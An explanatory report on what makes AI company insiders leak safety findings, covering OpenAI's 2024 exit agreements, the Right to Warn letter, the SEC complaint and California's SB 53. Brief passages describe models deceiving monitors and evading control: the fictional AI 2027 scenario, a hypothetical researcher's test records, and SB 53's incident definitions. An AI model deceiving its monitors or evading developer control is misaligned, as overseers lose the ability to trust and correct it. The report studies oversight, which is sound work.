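# How likely AI company insiders are to leak alarming safety findings

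## What a leak is and what has to happen before one occurs

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release and monitor them afterwards for signs of danger, such as a model being able to help someone make a weapon or misleading the people who check its work. A safety finding is any result of this testing or monitoring that bears on whether the model is dangerous. The company holds the result and mostly decides who hears of it, though outside evaluators have begun to get some access. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access", though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR but redacted some of the findings METR could share. Otherwise, the public depends on the company or its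 employees to disclose findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, describes disclosure by employees as something for "exceptional circumstances".

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how much could depend on one such employee. In it, the safety team at an invented company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its newest model is working against them. The managers are interested but do not stop using the model. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House, already nervous, sets up a joint committee of officials and company managers to oversee the project. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In the other, which *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) summarises, the company shuts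 it down. The scenario is not evidence about how often people leak, but it does explain why someone planning for such a year would want to know.

### Four acts

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco has test records showing that an unreleased model deceives the people and software monitoring it. She could tell the California Attorney General, a private safety organisation or a newspaper. She could also tell her boss, or say publicly that she is worried without sharing the records. People tend to call all of these acts "leaking", or all of them "whistleblowing", depending on whose side they are on.

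An insider who goes to her manager, the board or a company hotline makes an internal report. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to do this, according to the summary the California Legislature published with the law. People outside the company get nothing from an internal report unless the company acts on it or someone later subpoenas the records.

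A protected disclosure is a report for which an employer may not lawfully punish the person who made it, because a whistleblower law covers both its recipient and its subject. The relevant section of California's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, lists the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients. The researcher would need to be a "covered employee", meaning that her duties bring her under these rules. She would also need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI law. Neither newspapers nor private safety organisations are on the list. An internal report can be protected too, but a report to the Attorney General informs a public official. The public learns rather little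 from these reports. From 2027, officials are to release anonymised summaries of them, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

A general warning is a public statement of concern that reveals no confidential evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and that the public cannot rely on all of them to share it, but they disclosed none of that information. Readers of such a letter learn that informed people are worried but cannot check whether they are right. Warnings can be quite detailed. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) relayed fears about unreleased models from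 more than two dozen unnamed sources, which is close to a leak.

A leak means passing confidential information to someone outside the company without permission. If the researcher sends her records to a newspaper or a safety nonprofit, outsiders can read the test, look for the flaw in it and ask the company specific questions, which a warning alone would not let them do. They may also get information they should not have. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain each other's secrets by poaching staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

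Under that definition, whether a disclosure is a leak depends on permission, and outsiders often can't tell who had it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into contacts with an outside safety researcher. The company told CBS News, in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, that they had broken its procedures, but didn't specify what the information was. The three deny ever sharing anything confidential, and one of them told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to the outside researcher. The published facts don't establish whether there was a leak. The researcher's visit to the Attorney General is easier to classify. It isn't a leak, because the law permits it even if her employer objects. If no whistleblower law covered her concern, the same visit with the same folder would be a leak.

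### The chain

Five conditions must be met before a leak occurs. Someone must have access to the finding, recognize that it is alarming, find that raising it internally is impossible or useless, decide to go outside the company, and have enough evidence to be believed. The chance that any one person leaks is the product of the chances of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones are met, so it can't be larger than the smallest of them. With made-up numbers, if four of the conditions each have an 80% chance of being met and the fifth has a 5% chance, that person has about a 2% chance of leaking. A leak is more likely when more people have access, although colleagues with the same managers and contracts will tend to be deterred together.

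Who can see a finding depends as much on how a company runs its computers as on whom it trusts. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reported that anybody at OpenAI who could open the main code store could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. Such controls are meant to stop spies and hackers, and the story followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused of planting a recording device. They also shrink the need-to-know group, the people inside the company who can see a given finding. In *AI 2027*, the company restricts access partly to prevent leaks. When the government requires security clearances, the company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety for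 fear that they might blow the whistle. The San Francisco researcher is in the need-to-know group because she handles the test records, but a colleague two desks away may not be.

Recognising the finding as alarming is difficult. In the same scenario, tools that read the model's internal states keep signalling thoughts of deception, but the tools are prone to false alarms, and each oddity taken alone could be the ordinary strangeness of AI systems. The safety team becomes alarmed only when it puts the pieces together, and even then other researchers reply that the evidence is inconclusive. This is an important difference from whistleblowing elsewhere. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, sampled thirty well-known whistleblowers at random from public lists, with cases from 1978 to 2020, and found that at least 90% knew the general scope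 and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, which was most often fraud or safety violations. Someone who finds a second set of account books knows what they mean, whereas someone looking at a detector that goes off too often has only an inference, which a sensible colleague might dispute. There may also be no wrongdoing in the legal sense to report.

The next link is that internal reporting has failed, or that the insider expects it to. Of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, half made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, while at least 83% made their last report outside. This suggests that some tried their employer, got nowhere and moved on, while those who started outside may have judged in advance that reporting internally was pointless. There is some evidence that AI staff expect internal reporting to fail. In *Call on AI Companies*, campaigners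 reported from interviews that many insiders do not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems; one insider anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf. The employees in the Reuters story had spent years warning OpenAI's leaders about poor security, and some had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

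Companies do sometimes act on what their tests show. CBS News reported that OpenAI had decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Holding back a model removes much of the reason to leak. A year without leaks is therefore hard to interpret. There may have been few alarming findings, the companies may have dealt with them, or the people who saw them may have been too frightened to speak.

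Fear mostly affects the decision to take a concern outside the organization. Beri and Baker found that retaliation (dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to someone for reporting) was a deterrent in 43–83% of their cases, social cost in 47–77%, and doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%. The ranges are wide because the sources on many cases lacked this information. All of the cases involve people who went ahead anyway, and 57–67% of them suffered retaliation. At least 87% had a moral motive. At least a third also seem to have had a grudge, and about a quarter had some prospect of financial gain.

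An AI researcher faces those deterrents and others specific to her work. She will almost certainly have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the Institute for Law & AI argues deters people even when a court might refuse to enforce it. Those who left OpenAI before it changed its exit agreements in 2024 risked losing shares they had already earned. Disclosing trade secrets can also lead to a lawsuit or prosecution, though the law makes an exception for telling an official or a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. But a model's deception of its monitors isn't necessarily a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observed that California's general whistleblower statute has the same gap, since it protects only reports of lawbreaking.

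What happens to colleagues also influences insiders. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones before the company fired them, and one of the three told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his account may be biased. But *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter from two years earlier, suggests similar fear. Five of its thirteen signatories still worked at the companies in question, and four of those five withheld their names even though the letter disclosed nothing.

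The last requirement is evidence. A newspaper can print a general warning on the researcher's word alone, but to report a specific finding it needs the records and someone who can interpret them. Officials also have to sort through many claims. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial misconduct, received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Awards come well after the tips that earn them, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they give an idea of how many other claims an undocumented one would compete with. Documents help a claim stand out, but they also help an employer trace its source, because the records that would convince a stranger are the ones that few people could have copied. Only four people in the thirty-case sample sought anonymity,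 and two of them later lost it.

### What the evidence can tell

Nobody outside the companies has a list of the alarming findings that stayed inside, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction leak. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind is more informative about some of the steps leading to a leak than about others.

Contracts and statutes are the firmest evidence. They establish what a company could do to the researcher and whom she could tell without giving it a lawful reason to punish her. They are a less reliable guide to how she would behave, because people obey contracts that no court would enforce and overlook laws that would have protected them. The Institute for Law & AI expects that, by default, many people with valuable information will not come forward, partly because they are uncertain about the law.

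The public record of AI insiders' disclosures shows that some people get through the whole chain and which of the four acts they choose, but it leaves out everyone who stopped at an earlier link. Studies of whistleblowers in other industries often have the same defect. Beri and Baker, for example, acknowledge that their sample includes only famous people who tipped successfully. Surveys of whole workforces are better because they include employees who saw misconduct and kept quiet, but they mostly cover familiar kinds of misconduct, and few respondents stood to lose what an AI researcher would.

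Experiments are the only source with a proper denominator, because researchers can set how many people see wrongdoing and then count how many report it. However, nobody in a laboratory study loses a career. Probability estimates add no facts and are only as good as the guesses behind them, but they can show which guess about which step toward a leak most affects the result.

Direct answers from AI staff would be more useful than much of this evidence. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University about barriers to speaking up, open to staff at six developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has promised a report. The respondents will be people willing to answer a survey about whistleblowing, so they may be a little braver or angrier than their colleagues.

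## Exit agreements, equity and confidentiality rules at AI companies

Most of what a company can do to an employee who talks depends on contracts she signed when she joined or left. AI companies seldom publish these contracts. OpenAI's are the best known because in May 2024 former employees gave them to Kelsey Piper of Vox, which published several.

### The departures of May 2024

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems far more capable than people under human control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained a few days later that he thought the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Others from the safety and policy teams had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, who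 posted that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that is generally smarter than humans). Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on 22 May that she had quit. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that she shared Leike's concerns and had others, including how the company made decisions and enforced its own policies.

Most people who had left OpenAI said nothing, and outsiders wondered whether they had left in protest against a secret project. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) attributed their silence to an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested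 equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, which left him free to talk about it when those who had signed could not. VentureBeat reported that he gave up his vested equity so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so by its account he should still have his. But when he refused, he expected to lose what he thought would become a huge sum.

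### How the papers worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity. Business Insider reported a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in units. At those rates, units made up more than 60% of pay, and three years of grants were worth about $1.5 million before any change in price.

Employees held the units through holding companies, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) contains the rules for one of them. Units vested over four years, a quarter on the first anniversary and the rest monthly. Under section 7.5, OpenAI could treat even vested units as cancelled if a departing employee didn't sign a general release within 60 days. The cancellation was backdated to the day they left, and they had to return some of the money they had received since. Under section 7.2,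 nobody could sell or give away units without the company's consent.

Suppose the San Francisco researcher had resigned from OpenAI in early 2024. She would have received a letter like the one that OpenAI (2024) sent to another departing employee, telling her that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. A general release ordinarily waives the right to sue, but this one was a 25-paragraph contract that did much more.

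Under paragraph 1, she would get only the vested units she already had in return for signing, and no severance pay. In paragraph 6 she gave up every legal claim against OpenAI arising from anything that had happened so far, including claims for retaliation and for "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except claims that the law does not allow people to waive.

Paragraph 10 banned her from mentioning the agreement. She could discuss its terms with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but was liable if any of them repeated what she said. In paragraph 12 she renewed the confidentiality promise she had made on joining. It covered trade secrets, computer programs, policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and "philosophies". She needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. Her test records would clearly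 have fallen under paragraph 12, and paragraph 13 barred her from keeping copies.

Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, barred her from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date. It could cover true statements, because a derogatory statement, unlike a defamatory one, doesn't have to be false.

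Paragraph 11 gave these promises their force. If she broke the promises on secrecy, confidentiality or non-disparagement, OpenAI could claim damages and legal fees and take back anything it had paid her under the agreement, including equity. The company had made her own units the payment for signing, so even after she signed, it could still try to take them back if she ever talked. A private arbitrator would decide any dispute, without a judge or jury.

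The release lapsed if she did not sign it within seven days, although the letter gave her 60. Vox reported that when one former employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another former employee was told that not signing "could impact your equity". As worded, section 7.5 required only a release of claims, so a plain waiver might have been enough to keep the units, but someone with a week to decide and no lawyer was unlikely to work that out.

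After one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers if he didn't sign. Tender offers are occasions when a private company lets staff sell their equity, and at OpenAI they were almost the only way to turn units into money. Vox quoted a California employment lawyer who called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

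On paper, paragraphs 5 and 20 of the release still allowed her to file complaints with government agencies and give them information, although she gave up any money that might come from it. The release did not allow her to give the records to a newspaper, or to tell one that she thought the company reckless, even if she shared no records.

### Altman's denial

On 18 May, the day after Piper's story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message that also leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

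Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department, had signed the letter containing the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the papers for the holding company on 10 April 2023.

The signatures are not equally strong evidence against the three executives. Kwon signed a short letter that stated the threat in one plain sentence, so he could not easily claim to have missed it. Altman signed a long corporate agreement that contained the rule cancelling units, which he said he hadn't known about. He hadn't signed the release, which contained the lifelong ban on criticism. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so Altman's signature is evidence against his denial but doesn't prove that he lied.

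In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, submitted a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that Sam Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how far he was involved in them. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief in a bitter lawsuit, so his account may be biased. But as a former employee, he was better placed to know than an outsider inferring Altman's role from signatures.

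### What OpenAI lifted and what it left in place

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

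In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg did not name anyone who had one, but a senior person with a good lawyer is more likely to negotiate one than a junior engineer. The exception may therefore have applied mostly to the people closest to the company's decisions.

The emails varied, and former employees compared them in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written shortly after the release. Some recipients had read that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another, who had left before staff received equity, was released only from the promises not to disparage the company or poach its staff. The ban on mentioning the agreement apparently still applied, so saying "OpenAI released me" would reveal a contract whose existence was secret, and this person asked the personnel department for permission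 before saying anything publicly. Another commenter pointed out that the agreement's own terms allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear.

The post proposed a way around this problem, modelled on the warrant canary. Some American companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete it if they receive one. The post invited former OpenAI staff to declare that they were free to criticise the company, so that the silence of the rest would suggest that they might not be. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and that only five had publicly said OpenAI had released them. Some of those on the list worked at the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, or at independent evaluators. One commenter thought this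 was less alarming because people in such jobs avoid publicly criticising individual companies anyway.

| Promise | What it forbids | After the emails of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Criticism likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, even if true and based on public facts | Lifted, except where the clause was mutual |
| Secrecy of the agreement | Telling most people what the agreement contains | Unclear, because the wording of the emails varied |
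| Confidentiality | Revealing non-public information about the company, favourable or not | Still in force |

Former employees still had a duty of confidentiality because they had agreed to it in a separate contract when they were hired, and paragraph 19 of the release stated that this contract stayed in effect. Even if OpenAI had cancelled every exit agreement, the hiring contracts would still have applied. From late May 2024 the San Francisco researcher could have said on television that OpenAI was careless about safety and cited its public record, but she could not have described the test that made her think so.

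A former OpenAI employee who now works at METR, the evaluator, argued in the comments that confidentiality agreements had always been a more important restriction than the non-disparagement clause. In this person's experience, these agreements were one of the biggest obstacles to criticizing AI companies on safety grounds, because they covered anything an insider had seen on the job, while the non-disparagement clause only affected criticism based on public information. Informal pressure came next. A company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts. The threat to equity had never affected this person's decisions, but wanting to be known as someone who keeps agreements, and whom companies could therefore trust with confidential information, probably had.

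That's one person's account, and they had sold their units the year before. But it fits what happened in June, when former staff started talking and offered few facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges looked thin because employees' agreements stopped them from saying more.

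The episode also gives a rough idea of how long people who have signed to keep a secret can keep it. According to Kwon, the provision had been in place for about five years. Hundreds of people had probably seen the papers, and any of them could have understood the threat without technical training, yet the terms stayed out of the press until after Kokotajlo refused to sign. The notes to the forum post list six other former employees who said they had not signed the agreement or were not bound by it, and some of them may never have received one. Even if all six had refused, as Kokotajlo did, the seven would be only about 1.4% of the 500 or so people who may have signed. This figure doesn't show how often warnings were suppressed, because many of the others may have had no criticism to make.

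Once the story broke, people leaked readily, and by 22 May Vox had hundreds of pages. The first person to break the silence had taken most of the risk, and those who followed knew that a journalist was interested and that the company was already apologising. If leaks of safety findings followed the same pattern, they would come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them. However, a contract is much easier to interpret than a test result, and leaking one gives nothing useful to a competitor or a bomb-maker.

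### The letter of June 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI's emails, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including two who had already left OpenAI. Those two may have worried about the exemption for mutual clauses, about being able to sell their units, or about new employers who disliked publicity. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

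The signatories asked companies to adopt four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements forbidding criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. OpenAI had already conceded much of this, but Vox had pointed out that the company still hadn't promised to let critics sell their units on the same terms as everyone else. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work".

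Under the second principle, companies would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, companies would establish a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also raise concerns about risk publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

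Only the fourth principle dealt with leaks. The signatories wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

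Under the letter's first three principles, the researcher could have criticised the company, reported anonymously and warned others. Under the fourth, she could have taken her records to a newspaper and kept her job, if she had tried the proper channels and they had failed. But a company would say that its process was adequate and that it had considered her concern and disagreed, and the letter didn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

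The principles were requests. A company that adopted them would be making a promise, and an employee who relied on that promise would have to trust the company not to dispute whether other processes had failed.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

Some insiders went to the government instead. On 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they cited a formal complaint already filed and asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024)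 reports that they also urged the SEC to check OpenAI's efforts to comply since then.

The SEC was a clever choice of regulator because it could act on a contract that gagged people, whatever the subject, while no federal agency was responsible for the safety of AI models as such. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, which relays the Reuters report, adds that the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of requiring employees to waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing. The whistleblowers wanted a fine for each improper agreement.

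The 2024 release partly supports them. It expressly allowed a former employee to give information to government agencies. But in paragraph 5 she waived any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf, and in paragraph 20 she waived further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an agency's investigation. An SEC award comes from the agency, not the employer, so a lawyer could argue that neither waiver covers it. An employee reading the paragraphs without a lawyer could easily conclude that she would get nothing. The award is meant to compensate people for the risk of reporting, so a contract that appears to cancel it removes a reason to report, even if reporting remains lawful.

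Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a long-standing critic of agreements that silence whistleblowers, took up the complaint. In a letter dated 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman to say by 15 August whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023. He also asked how many times employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it. An employee who has to ask her employer before going to a regulator identifies herself as the person with something to report. The SEC investigates in private, so a lack of news about a complaint isn't a sign that the agency has dismissed it.

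Contracts that stop employees from going to regulators are legally weaker than they used to be. California's SB 53 bans company rules that prevent covered employees from making the reports the law protects. Employees must still keep company information confidential from everyone else as a condition of the job, and OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information.

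### What companies promise about a finding

Exit agreements matter to someone who is leaving. An employee who stays and wants to know what her company must do with an alarming result would look first at its safety framework, the policy that explains how a developer will look for catastrophic risks and respond to them. The framework bears on the third link in the chain, whether internal reporting works, because it should specify who must hear about the result and who can stop a release.

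In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

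Parts of the governance score matter to a would-be whistleblower. The median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check what happened to a finding independently of the team that wanted to release the model. Most companies also described major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

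Vague promises make internal reporting harder because the researcher may not know whom to tell and, if her managers do nothing, may not be able to show that they broke a rule. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a company has promised to "consider" a pause, its managers can keep that promise by considering one and deciding against it, and she would have nothing to report except her own view that they were wrong.

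The graders scored documents, and they acknowledge that a company's actions may not match its documented commitments. A developer could ignore a good framework, or have a poor one but a chief executive who listens to the safety team. The scores can also go out of date, because companies revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened a commitment without a clear explanation. Staff who joined under the stronger version might well take that as a reason to distrust the current one.

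### What equity does to a potential leaker

In May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, which removed the most direct financial threat, but several others remained. Vox found clauses in the holding company's papers that let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Other clauses gave it full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. The promise would cover the dismissal clauses, but a person planning a leak would have to trust OpenAI to keep it even for an employee who had given test records to a newspaper.

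Being unable to sell equity is a milder threat, but it lasts longer. The former employee who moved to METR had wanted to sell sooner to avoid a conflict of interest, but opportunities were occasional, and OpenAI didn't allow this person to donate the units or give them to a colleague. A former employee who can't sell depends on the company's goodwill for years after leaving. Selling at the first opportunity ends that dependence, so the people freest to speak are likely to be those who left some time ago and cashed out, whose knowledge of the current models is also the most out of date.

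Employees' equity would discourage leaks even if companies gave up all power over it. A leak that delayed a model or brought in regulators could lower the value of the leaker's own equity and her friends'. This deterrent grows with the company's valuation. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion when Vox reported on the agreements. Dilution aside, a stake worth $1.5 million then would be worth $15 million at a valuation of $800 billion. With the same salary and the same evidence, its holder would have more to lose by leaking.

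Equity can also make it easier to speak out. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth can pay a lawyer and go without a salary for a few years, which few whistleblowers in other industries could do. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. I would guess that equity makes people quieter until they sell it and bolder afterwards, but Kokotajlo spoke out while he expected to lose his equity.

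### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep secrets, since competitors and foreign governments would like to know how their models work. The case of the OpenAI engineer and the recording device suggests that spying is a real danger. Safety also requires some secrecy. Stelling and colleagues check, among other things, whether a safety framework includes information security controls to stop outsiders from stealing a model. A company would struggle to provide those controls if its staff handed out internal documents whenever they were worried.

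This justifies a confidentiality agreement, but it is a much weaker reason for the other promises in OpenAI's exit papers. A rival learns nothing from a former employee's opinion of facts that are already public, and a spy has no use for the terms of a severance contract. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* made the same distinction, supporting contracts that stop the spread of insights into making AI more capable but opposing those that forbid criticism of companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

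It is harder to decide how much a confidentiality agreement should cover. OpenAI's definition of proprietary information included its practices and policies, so news that the company had skipped a test would have been as confidential as a model's design. The public might gain a lot from learning about a skipped test, while a competitor would gain little. A narrower agreement could protect designs, code and dangerous technical detail while leaving staff free to disclose whether the company had kept its safety commitments. Some findings would still involve both kinds of information, because a convincing account of what a model did in a test often reveals how the testers got it to do it.

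The former employee at METR described someone else's idea for dealing with such cases. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a given level of capability until it had a particular safeguard. Employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to the statement. If the promise was false, outsiders would learn that someone inside thought so, without seeing any confidential record. The objection would be as hard for them to check as a general warning, and an employee with a grudge could abuse the system, but a journalist or an official would know which promise to ask about.

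## What California's SB 53 protects

State law can override a confidentiality agreement. The most specific such law for staff at the biggest AI developers in California is SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) has two main parts. The longer one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The shorter one adds whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code, under which employees may report breaches of the transparency act, among other things.

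### Which companies it covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Computing power the developer intends to use also counts, so the law covers a company once it starts a large enough training run, long before the public sees the model.

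A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so it would be "large" as soon as it began a training run of that size.

On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is now old, and it relied on public information about computing power, which companies seldom disclose in full. When Anthropic wrote to support the bill, it described itself as a frontier developer and expected the law to bind Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well. Anthropic and Google have probably crossed the computing threshold by now. An employee who knows the size of her company's training runs can judge better than an outsider whether it is a frontier developer.

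SB 53 bars every frontier developer from retaliating against whistleblowers or using contracts that gag staff, and requires them all to tell staff their rights. Only large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and publish a safety framework, and only they face fines under the transparency act.

### What counts as a danger

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code part of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

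- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

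A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

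The whistleblower rules cover slightly more than the transparency act. They include dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, even one below the computing threshold. They also count a theft of weights that only damages property, whereas the transparency act requires death or injury. This could protect many more people, since a security engineer who guards the weights is arguably responsible for the risk of such a theft. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company's staff. On a narrow reading, only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk would qualify. No court seems to have chosen between these readings yet.

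### All staff or only risk staff

Commentators disagree about whom the law protects. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a note for California lawyers, described the law as protecting employees in general, including when they report catastrophic risk. CalMatters (2025) wrote that it protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents.

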